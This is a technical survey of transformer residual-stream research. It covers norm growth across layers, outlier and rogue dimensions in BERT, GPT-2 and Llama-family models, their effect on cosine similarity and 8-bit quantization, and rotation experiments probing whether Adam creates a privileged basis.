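In a trained network, a layer's strength depends on the length of its output relative to the stream, not on the stream's length alone. Suppose a model's stream grows by 4.5% per layer, and we divide it by 1.045 at each layer and shrink the block's output to match the new scale. The stream now has a constant length, but every block receives the same normalized input and the model makes the same predictions. Growth could still do harm during training by making it difficult for later layers to learn large enough outputs.

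Each remedy above changes something besides norm growth. Sun and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of growth in their tests of LayerNorm Scaling against scaled initialization, an older method that starts training with smaller feed-forward weights. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better.

| Change to the pre-norm model | 130M parameters | 250M parameters | Variance in the final layer (130M) |
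|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.73 | 21.92 | Up to 175 |
| Scaled initialization | 26.04 | 20.98 | Up to 175 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 | About 25 |

Scaled initialization gave 71% of the improvement in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one, although it didn't prevent the variance from growing. Most of the benefit is therefore available without limiting the final growth. Dividing the blocks' outputs by √l, instead of their inputs, lowered perplexity by only 0.20 in the smaller model. That difference may be noise, because dividing the stream just before normalization made perplexity 0.24 worse than the baseline, even though it should have almost no effect since normalization cancels it.

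A test in *Peri-LN* fixed the gains on the block outputs at one, so that no layer could add a longer vector to the stream than another. The loss was still lower than with pre-norm, and the gradient had fewer sudden jumps. Letting the gains vary helped slightly more. Because a fixed-size output becomes a smaller share of the stream with depth, part of the benefit of output normalization seems to come from steadier training rather than from giving later layers more influence.

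The strongest evidence against norm growth as the cause of weak deep layers comes from Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE, which scales each block's input and output by gains that are a learned function of depth. During training, the gains came to shrink the blocks' inputs and amplify their outputs, and the stream's variance rose to between 4 and 100 times that of the standard model. At 1.3 billion parameters, LayerRoPE still reached the pre-norm model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less compute.

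They also trained narrow models with 48 to 512 layers. LayerRoPE kept improving almost up to 512 layers, while Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. These models had at most 111 million parameters, so the ranking may differ for large ones. But LayerRoPE increases norm growth and still benefits from more layers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that growth itself makes deep layers useless.

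Deep layers may be removable for other reasons. Deleting a late layer alters the input to fewer subsequent layers than deleting an early one. Extra layers may also perform no new kind of computation. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the residual stream of a shallow model to that of a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

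*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that similar layers reduce error by averaging, much as averaging repeated measurements does. It finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth. If the part of the error that depends on depth is proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, removing one of 32 layers raises that part by only about 3%, so no single layer is essential.

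A correlation between norm growth and weak deep layers is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that deeper models had both higher variance at the end of the network and less effective layers. Adding layers would produce both results even if neither caused the other. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that the training schedule also matters. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training generally made more use of their depth than models trained at full depth from the start, with or without LayerNorm Scaling.

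## Outlier dimensions in BERT, GPT-2 and larger language models

Outlier dimensions, unlike norm growth, are evidence about whether the residual stream has a privileged basis. Researchers first studied them in BERT and related models, where disabling two of 768 coordinates can ruin the model's predictions.

### Disabling the outliers

BERT, which learns to fill in masked words, is post-norm, so the gain and offset in each layer's last LayerNorm help set a coordinate's value in the stream itself. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) used these parameters to find outlier dimensions. They looked for coordinates whose gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. (They loosened these limits for BERT-large and for RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT.) In BERT-base, which has 12 layers,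 they identified coordinates 308 and 381. An extreme gain can be small, as in layers 4 to 9, where coordinate 381 has the smallest gain of all 768 coordinates.

They then set the gain and offset of the outliers to zero in every layer, which makes those entries of the residual stream zero after each layer. In BERT-base this changes 48 parameters out of 110 million. The table gives the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text, where lower is better. For the random controls, they disabled the same number of ordinary coordinates and averaged the loss over 1,000 random draws.

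| Model | Outliers | Loss, full model | Loss, random coordinates disabled | Loss, outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

RoBERTa's loss of 7.85 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,600, against 7 for the intact model.

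Disabling both outliers also lowered scores on language tasks. When Kovaleva and colleagues did this after fine-tuning BERT-base on each task, the score for rating how similar two sentences are fell 44.1 points from 88.8, and the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell 27.9 points from 84.1. Disabling random pairs of coordinates changed no score by more than about a point. The two outliers affected tasks differently. Disabling coordinate 308 alone lowered the sentence similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammar score by about 2, while disabling coordinate 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. But the model can learn to do without both coordinates, since every score came within 3 points of the full model's when the researchers disabled them before fine-tuning.

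The random controls are weaker than they appear, because an ordinary coordinate is usually near zero already. Zeroing it changes little, whereas zeroing an outlier moves the stream far from the values the later layers were trained on. A comparison in BERT-base partly addresses this problem. Disabling the 24 largest offsets, wherever they occurred, together with their gains, raised the loss to 3.42, compared with 4.53 for the two outliers. Disabling large parameters therefore does more harm when they share a coordinate across layers. Disabling the outliers in the last layer alone had little effect.

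Because GPT-2 is pre-norm, Kovaleva and colleagues removed a coordinate by zeroing the feed-forward weights that write to it. Removing one coordinate from the 770-million-parameter version raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

The outliers' positions seem to vary by chance between training runs. Two published copies of BERT-base have them at different coordinates. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the drop in task scores and found the outliers at coordinates 218 and 674 in a BERT-base trained from another random start. In each case, the large values are concentrated in individual coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues used rotation experiments to investigate why.

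### Rogue dimensions and cosine similarity

Outliers also distort a common measure of similarity. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Researchers often use cosine similarity to estimate how similar two words are in meaning. Two random words should score near zero, but earlier work had found that almost any two tokens in GPT-2's last layer score close to one. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into one term per coordinate to see which coordinates were responsible. They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four models with 768 coordinates, including XLNet, which is trained to predict the words of a text in varying orders. For each model, the table shows the layer with the highest average cosine.

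| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

They named these coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one of them averages 180, while the layer's other coordinates average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, had average cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth of the average.

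One large shared coordinate can give two otherwise unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. If two vectors each have 767 random, independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the products of matching entries nearly cancel when summed, so the cosine is about 0, give or take 0.04. If both vectors also have a 50 in a 768th coordinate, the dot product rises to about 2,500 and each squared length to about 767 + 2,500 = 3,267. The cosine becomes 2,500 / 3,267, or about 0.77.

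Outliers vary between vectors, which harms cosine similarity more than a shared constant would. A constant would raise every score, but the order of the pairs would still reflect the other 767 coordinates. In the example, unrelated vectors would score 0.77 and identical ones 1. If the second of the unrelated vectors has a 10 where the first has a 50, their cosine falls to about 0.30 with every other entry unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the largest coordinate and checking how well the remaining ones predicted the original cosines. The remaining coordinates explained under 5% of the variance in layer 11 of BERT and under 3% in the last layer of XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer they explained 82%, but removing three coordinates cut this to 23%.

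A simple remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean over a large sample of tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies on the same scale. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity from four published collections, using vectors averaged over hundreds of sentences per word. Standardizing brought the cosines closer to the ratings in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT. The late layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent decline in late layers came largely from taking cosines between unstandardized vectors.

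*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) reports a similar benefit from setting the outliers in BERT's output vectors to zero. The best correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.63 on one benchmark. The accuracy of classifiers trained on the vectors hardly changed, presumably because a classifier can learn to give an unhelpful coordinate a small weight.

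Rotating GPT-2's residual stream would not change its average cosine of 0.885, but it could change the effect of standardizing each coordinate. If a random rotation spread the dominant direction over all 768 coordinates, they would all have about the same inflated standard deviation, and dividing by it would leave that direction dominant. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, subtracting the mean did not bring the cosines close to human ratings, but standardizing did. This is good evidence that the excess variance lies along coordinate axes.

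### Dominance and importance

Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not necessarily have much effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in a single layer and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

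Cosine similarity weighs a coordinate by its size alone, whereas the model multiplies it by learned weights. If the prediction matrix multiplies a coordinate of 180 by weights of about 0.001, each token's score shifts by about 0.18. This is less than the shift of 0.5 from an ordinary coordinate of 1 with a weight of 0.5. A shift that is the same for every token also does not change the softmax output.

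This can be reconciled with the collapse that Kovaleva and colleagues saw, because they disabled coordinates in all layers at once and also found little effect when they disabled them in the last layer alone. The model's dependence on the outlier probably builds up across earlier layers, each of which receives a stream that still contains it. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that zeroing a rogue dimension often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, though not in proportion to its share of the cosine.

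The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Between layers 2 and 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. Massive activations occur on the same kinds of token, so averages over all tokens in these models probably mix the two effects.

### Position

Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to position embeddings, the learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token's initial vector to mark its place in the text. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest entry of the stream on every token they examined, and the largest entry in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth onwards. In the BERT model they studied, the outlier appears in only the first position's embedding, but on nearly all tokens after the first LayerNorm. They suggest that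 the LayerNorm parameters, which all positions share, recreate it at every position.

To test whether position embeddings cause outliers, RoBERTa was trained twice from scratch, once with them and once without. The model with position embeddings developed an outlier at coordinate 81, while the model without them developed none. However, the second model could not use word order, and its perplexity was 354 instead of 4.3. It may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little.

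Kovaleva and colleagues found evidence that position embeddings do not directly produce the outliers in BERT. When they zeroed the outlier coordinates in BERT's input embeddings, including the position embeddings, the large values still appeared in later layers. Position embeddings could at most cause the outliers to start forming during training. Even that is unlikely to be a general cause, because Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also have outlier dimensions, although they encode position inside attention and add no position vector to the residual stream.

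### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues proposed that token frequency causes the outliers. In BERT-base, the size of coordinates 308 and 381 on a token correlates with the token's frequency in the training data far more than the size of random coordinates does. For coordinate 381, the correlation is highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also does the most damage. Coordinate 308 fits the explanation less well, because its correlation is strongest in the early layers but disabling it affects word prediction most in the late ones. Tokens with large outlier values also tend to receive attention from most other tokens, and in an example the researchers plotted, this pattern disappeared when they disabled the outliers.

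A correlation could have many causes, so three copies of the smaller BERT-medium were trained from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The accuracies are for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training text | Full model | Most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
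| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the frequencies cut the damage from 12.7 points to 2.4, which supports the frequency account. However, Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the altered text also made the model worse overall. A worse model may rely less on any one coordinate. The second row is harder to explain, because the separator is among the most frequent tokens and making it about ten times rarer more than doubled the damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model had only one harmful outlier and so relied on it more.

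They also tested models for images, proteins and audio. Removing the image model's outliers cut its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found no outliers in the protein and audio models, and attribute this to the models' small vocabularies of about 30 to 40 tokens. But the image model has outliers even though it reads patches of pixels and has no vocabulary, so word frequency cannot be the only cause.

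### A default towards common words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median absolute value over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was in the top 1% of the absolute values pooled from all coordinates. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

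Setting these coordinates to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The altered models also predicted a wider range of tokens. In Llama, the number of distinct predictions rose from 8,034 to 12,030. The reverse experiment zeroed everything except the outliers. Pythia 12B then predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time, compared with under 0.1% when it kept the same number of random coordinates instead.

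The score for a token t is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly into an outlier part and the rest:

score_t = Σ(outliers) h_i w_(t,i) + Σ(others) h_i w_(t,i)

Here h is the vector after the final normalization and w_t is the row of the prediction matrix for token t. When Pythia predicts "the", the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to that token's score, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

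Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers raise the score of "the" even where it doesn't fit the context. In passages where Pythia predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the score of "the" and only a little to that of "States". Pythia predicts "States" because the other coordinates favour it by more than the outliers favour "the". The same pattern held for other words. The outliers therefore add a nearly fixed amount to the score of each common token, much like a bias term in the output, and the remaining coordinates adjust the prediction to the context.

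Pythia began overpredicting common words before it developed the outlier-based mechanism for doing so. It already did this with words such as "the" and "and" after 500 training steps, when its last layer had only one outlier dimension. By step 3,000 there were 22, but disabling them barely reduced accuracy until later in training. At step 16,000, disabling the outliers reduced accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%.

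This role appeared in five of the eight models. In OPT 13B and Gemma 2 9B, disabling the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and their contributions to the scores nearly cancelled. In the 12-billion-parameter Stable LM 2, disabling them cut accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2% but made predictions less varied. Puccetti and colleagues also found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often without its outliers. They disabled coordinates in all layers of a masked-word model, so the two findings could both be correct, but for different coordinates.

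None of these three accounts explains outliers in general. A later proposal, that outliers rescale the other coordinates through normalization, is based on newer models.

### Why outliers damage 8-bit arithmetic

Quantizing a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the memory it needs. The simplest method divides a vector by its largest absolute value, multiplies by 127 and rounds each entry to a whole number. If the largest absolute value is 3, the values that can be stored are about 0.02 apart. If it is 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and every entry with an absolute value below about 0.24 becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore erase much of the information in the other coordinates.

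Giving each token its own scale doesn't help, because an outlier dimension is large on most tokens. A separate scale for each coordinate would isolate the outlier, but it complicates matrix multiplication, where each output is a sum over coordinates, Σ x_i w_i. A single scale for the whole token can be factored out of this sum and applied once at the end, but scales that differ between coordinates must stay inside it unless they are folded into the weights beforehand.

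*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by splitting the sum. It uses 16-bit arithmetic for coordinates with any value of 6 or more, and 8-bit for the other 99.9% of values. The table gives perplexities for a family of models from Meta.

| Arithmetic | 125M parameters | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
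| 8-bit, a scale for each token and each output | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier coordinates in 16-bit | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain 8-bit arithmetic, the 13-billion-parameter model performed worse than the model half its size. Handling the outliers separately prevented the loss in performance at every size. Almost all the outlier coordinates took values of only one sign, so a method that shifts the range before rounding also did better than plain 8-bit arithmetic, reaching a perplexity of 13.47 on the largest model.

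Dettmers and colleagues then tracked how outliers spread as models grow. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached 6 in absolute value in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of tokens. They measured the vectors that enter the matrix multiplications, so the values include the effect of normalization and its gains. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. A 13-billion-parameter model had up to 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all within at most seven coordinates. Zeroing those coordinates raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random ones.

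The jump may not be due to size alone, because the 6-billion-parameter model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter one came from Meta. Outliers spread gradually when plotted against perplexity instead of parameter count, and Dettmers and colleagues concluded that size was one of several factors. Quantization can also damage small models. The smallest model in the table was hurt the most, as its perplexity rose the most relative to its 32-bit value.

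### Scale or training choices

A year later, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, argued that training choices, not size, determine whether a model is hard to quantize. Existing models suggested this, since Meta's OPT-175B was hard to quantize and the similarly large BLOOM-176B was fairly easy, but the two differed in too many respects to show why. The researchers, at Cohere, therefore trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and varied the training settings.

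Stronger weight decay during training reduced the drop in average task scores when models were converted to 8 bits. The drop was 0.09% with a decay of 0.1 and 1.36% with a decay of 0.001. Limiting the size of gradients also reduced the drop, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased it. Scores dropped more for models trained in fp16 than for models trained in bf16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values at lower precision. With fp16 and a decay of 0.01, the drop was 1.73%.

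Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a 52-billion-parameter model using the best settings. Quantizing it changed average scores by less than 0.3%, which shows that a large model need not be fragile under quantization. In earlier tests on a similar set of tasks, OPT-66B lost about 42% when quantized.

The experiments give less direct evidence about outlier dimensions themselves. None of the 6-billion-parameter variants had a coordinate that met the threshold of 6, and under looser definitions the number of outliers didn't clearly correlate with the damage from quantization. The experiments therefore show that a 6-billion-parameter model can be trained without outliers of that size, but they don't show which setting prevents them. The differences in quantization damage between settings were also far smaller than OPT's collapse in performance, so some other part of OPT's training probably contributed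 to that collapse.

It is unclear whether the learned gains make large values settle on particular coordinates. In the Cohere models, the gains varied more where quantization did more damage. But Ahmadian and colleagues found that every gain was exactly 1 in the version of OPT with about 6 billion parameters. Unless Meta folded them into other weights before releasing the model, the gains did not contribute to OPT's fragility under quantization. The optimizer also treats each coordinate separately, but Ahmadian and colleagues could not test its influence because they trained every variant with AdamW, a version of Adam.

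## Anthropic's rotation experiments on the privileged basis

The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022 lie along coordinate axes, even though a rotated network would work just as well. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why. They trained several versions of a 200-million-parameter transformer with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, changing the normalization or the basis to test possible causes.

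### From a threshold to kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues first counted outliers using the threshold from *LLM.int8()*, an absolute value of 6. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through the model and counted the coordinates that exceeded the threshold at least once. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, or roughly 2% to 5% of its coordinates, and the number grew with depth.

This count is a crude measure. A coordinate qualifies with a single large value in 131,072 tokens, so the count can include rare massive activations as well as outlier dimensions. The count also depends on the stream's scale. If every entry were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a batch of this size would probably contain no value above 6. With a standard deviation of 1.5, almost every coordinate would exceed 6 on at least one token. Norm growth alone could therefore raise the count in later layers. The researchers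 checked that a wide range of thresholds gave similar results, but they also wanted a measure without a threshold.

They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector h, with d coordinates and mean μ, it is

kurtosis = [(1/d) Σ (h_i − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ (h_i − μ)²]²

The fourth power gives a few large entries a lot of weight. Doubling the whole vector doesn't change the value, so norm growth doesn't affect it. Samples from a Gaussian give a value of about 3.

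Elhage and colleagues argue that a stream without a privileged basis should also give 3:

1. If no axis is special, each feature of the text points in a random direction. One can draw a random direction by sampling every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result to length 1. Most other distributions would not work, because they favour some directions over others.
2. A token's vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature on that token. Multiplying a Gaussian variable by a number gives another Gaussian, and so does adding independent Gaussians.
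3. The entries of the vector therefore behave like samples from a single Gaussian, with kurtosis 3.

Anthropic's researchers computed the kurtosis for each token separately and then averaged over many tokens. Pooling all the values first could be misleading. If half the tokens had Gaussian entries with a standard deviation of 1 and half had a standard deviation of 10, the pooled kurtosis would be 5.9 even though no axis was special.

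For example, a vector with 1,279 entries drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a single entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. The ordinary entries contribute about 3 each to the sum of fourth powers, or 3,837 in all, and the outlier contributes 160,000, so the mean fourth power is 128. The mean square is (1,279 + 400) / 1,280 = 1.31, and dividing 128 by its square, 1.72, gives the kurtosis. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all 1,280 coordinates at roughly 0.56 each. The vector keeps its length of 41, but its entries now look like samples from a slightly wider Gaussian, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

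The trained model behaved the same way. Its kurtosis was far above 3, and a fixed random rotation of the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found a kurtosis above 200 in many layers of Llama 2 7B, and about 3 in every layer after a random rotation.

A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that a basis is unprivileged. If every coordinate held its own feature and the feature strengths happened to be Gaussian, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this but expect many features to be sparse (absent on most tokens), which would produce heavier tails. A high kurtosis also doesn't indicate how many coordinates are special. In the example above, deleting one of the 1,280 entries would bring the kurtosis back to about 3.

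### LayerNorm and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, since it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, so it works the same way in any orthonormal basis. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. Outliers can therefore align with coordinate axes without mean subtraction or separate gains, though separate gains may still contribute in other models.

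Another explanation, from Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein, is that a network might keep large and small features in different coordinates so that the small ones aren't lost to rounding. In the common 16-bit format fp16, the representable numbers near 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether the trained RMSNorm model relied on its original axes to limit rounding errors. They rotated its residual stream and weights together by a random orthogonal matrix, which would not change the model's output in exact arithmetic. If the model relied on those axes, the rotated version should perform worse. It did perform worse on average, but the difference was tiny compared with the baseline loss of about 3.02, and much smaller than the variation between models trained from different random seeds.

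### Training in a rotated basis

Gradients also span many orders of magnitude, and rounding them during training might push large features towards the axes. Rotating a finished model cannot test this, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation for every read and write, while the other used a different rotation for each.

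The shared rotation separates the axes on which the computer stores the stream from the axes on which the blocks work. Let h be the stored stream. Each block reads Rh, computes an output u and adds Rᵀu to the stream:

h_next = h + Rᵀu

Multiplying both sides by R gives

R h_next = Rh + u

So the vector Rh follows the update of an ordinary transformer. In exact arithmetic, this model would train identically to an unrotated one, so the rotation changes only the axes on which the running sum is rounded. The outliers should lie on the axes of h if that rounding caused the alignment, and on the axes of Rh if the cause lies in the blocks or the training of their weights.

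The stored stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, while the rotated vectors, measured just before the feed-forward blocks, had tails about as heavy as the baseline's. The alignment therefore comes from computation inside the layers, not from how the stream is stored. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis, though "not completely airtight". Rounding could still play a role, because arithmetic inside the blocks also has limited precision and takes place on the axes where the outliers appeared.

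With independent rotations, the stored stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the vectors entering the feed-forward blocks had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer has only a small effect and that large outliers build up when all layers share the same axes.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, after slight differences during roughly the first billion tokens. Gong and colleagues found that independent rotations change a network's output, but they inserted the rotations into fixed weights. In Anthropic's experiments, the weights could adapt to the rotations during training, so the two results do not conflict.

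Transformers can thus learn equally well without outliers on coordinate axes, but they may still need large features. The model with independent rotations might have a dominant feature spread over many coordinates, which kurtosis would not detect. The result is also compatible with the collapse that Kovaleva and colleagues saw when they disabled two coordinates in BERT, since a trained model can depend heavily on a large feature even if its position on an axis is an accident of training.

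### Why suspicion fell on Adam

The remaining possible cause was the optimizer, Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so its step depends on the choice of axes. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 4) produces a move proportional to (1, 1), because each entry is divided by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along the gradient. Plain gradient descent moves along the gradient in both cases.

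This fits the results of training with rotations. Adam updates the weight matrices entry by entry, in the axes of each block. These axes stay aligned across blocks when all blocks share one rotation, but not when each block has its own.

*Sliding Networks* (2026) calculates that a single Adam step can make a Gaussian distribution non-Gaussian. In a toy network, the stream's coordinates start as independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 1. If the small constant in Adam's denominator is zero, the first step moves each coordinate up or down by the learning rate η, with equal probability. The result is an even mixture of two Gaussians, centred at η and −η. A plain gradient step would add another independent Gaussian to each coordinate, leaving the distribution Gaussian. Adam can therefore privilege the coordinate axes almost immediately. But the mixture has a kurtosis below 3, so this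 calculation doesn't explain why activations in trained models have such heavy tails.

Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. They ruled out other explanations but never changed the optimizer, so they could have missed a cause they hadn't considered. They wrote that an unidentified mechanism might also be at work, and left further tests to others. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, later made the direct comparison by training a model without Adam.

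Later work sometimes misstates the finding. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the view that Adam causes the alignment by saving gradients with finite precision. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes it by scaling each weight's update separately, and their experiments were evidence against finite precision as the cause.

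### Three meanings of "no privileged basis"

The phrase "no privileged basis" can stand for any of three claims:

- Rotating the stream and the weights together preserves the model's function.
- The coordinates of a trained model are statistically no different from random directions.
- Single coordinates are no more meaningful, as features of the text, than random directions.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the residual stream as having no privileged basis, because adjacent weights can absorb any rotation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* describes training as creating one, because some coordinates develop different statistics from the rest. Both are correct, since the first is about the functions a network can compute and the second is about the network that training produces.

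The claim about statistics is false for ordinary trained models. The baseline model and Llama 2 7B both have a kurtosis far above 3, and the excess disappears under rotation. But the same kind of model can learn equally well with a kurtosis of 3 in its stored stream, so the architecture does not require the excess.

In *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda uses "privileged" more broadly, to describe a geometry organized around the predicted token's direction in the prediction matrix. If the stream and the weights were rotated, that direction would rotate with them, so its importance isn't evidence that any coordinate is special.

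### Rotation in practice

Quantization methods now rely on the claim that rotation preserves the function the model computes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. Each new coordinate is then a sum of all the old ones, with weights of equal size and varying sign. With four coordinates, one such rotation turns (12, 1, −1, 2) into (7, 4, 6, 7). The vector's length is unchanged, but its largest entry falls from 12 to 7, so a quantizer can use finer steps.

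*QuaRot* folds this rotation into the weights and adds more rotations inside the blocks. The table gives perplexities for Llama 2 with its weights, activations, and stored keys and values all quantized.

| Model | Original | 8-bit, Hadamard rotation | 4-bit, Hadamard rotation | 4-bit, random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.47 | 5.50 | 6.10 | 7.45 |
| 13B | 4.88 | 4.90 | 5.40 | 5.84 |
| 70B | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.79 | 4.07 |

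The 8-bit results are good evidence that the rotation preserves the function the model computes. Perplexity stayed within 0.03 of the original at all three sizes, which would be unlikely if the rotation had altered that function. At 4 bits, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them had a perplexity of 83 on the 7B model.

The residual stream needs the same rotation throughout, or a correction wherever the rotation changes. *SliceGPT*, by Ashkboos and colleagues, uses different principal components at each block, so it adds a matrix to the skip connection that undoes one rotation and applies the next. *ConQuR* (2026), a quantization method, uses a single rotation for the whole stream, which avoids the extra multiplication.

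Rotated networks are equivalent only when the arithmetic is precise enough. Liu and colleagues applied 100 random rotations to Llama 2 7B and quantized each version's weights and activations to 4 bits. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks varied by up to 13 points across rotations, although all the versions compute the same function at full precision. Even with random Hadamard rotations, accuracy varied by up to 6 points. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the rotation while keeping the model's weights fixed. This training and further Hadamard rotations inside the blocks brought the 4-bit model to 64.0% accuracy, compared with 66.9% at full precision.

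*LATMiX* (2026) cites evidence that using rotation to spread out outliers can substantially harm performance with microscaling formats, in which each small group of values has its own scale. This is probably because an outlier left on its axis coarsens the scale of only one group, while rotation spreads its effect to all of them.

### Are single coordinates meaningful?

An outlier dimension can have unusual statistics without corresponding to a recognizable feature of the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that coordinates in small Pythia models scored no better than random directions on a test of interpretability. GPT-4 described each coordinate or random direction from text on which that direction was highly active, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's values on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

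A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each vector from a small number of learned directions. The directions it found scored much higher in the early layers. One of them responded mainly to apostrophes. The coordinate that responded most to apostrophes also took many of its highest values on them, but its middle and low values came mostly from other tokens.

Some coordinates nevertheless have an identifiable role. Macocco and colleagues showed that outlier dimensions in the last layer raise the scores of common words in several models. At most a few dozen coordinates are involved, and the effect comes more from the group than from any single coordinate.

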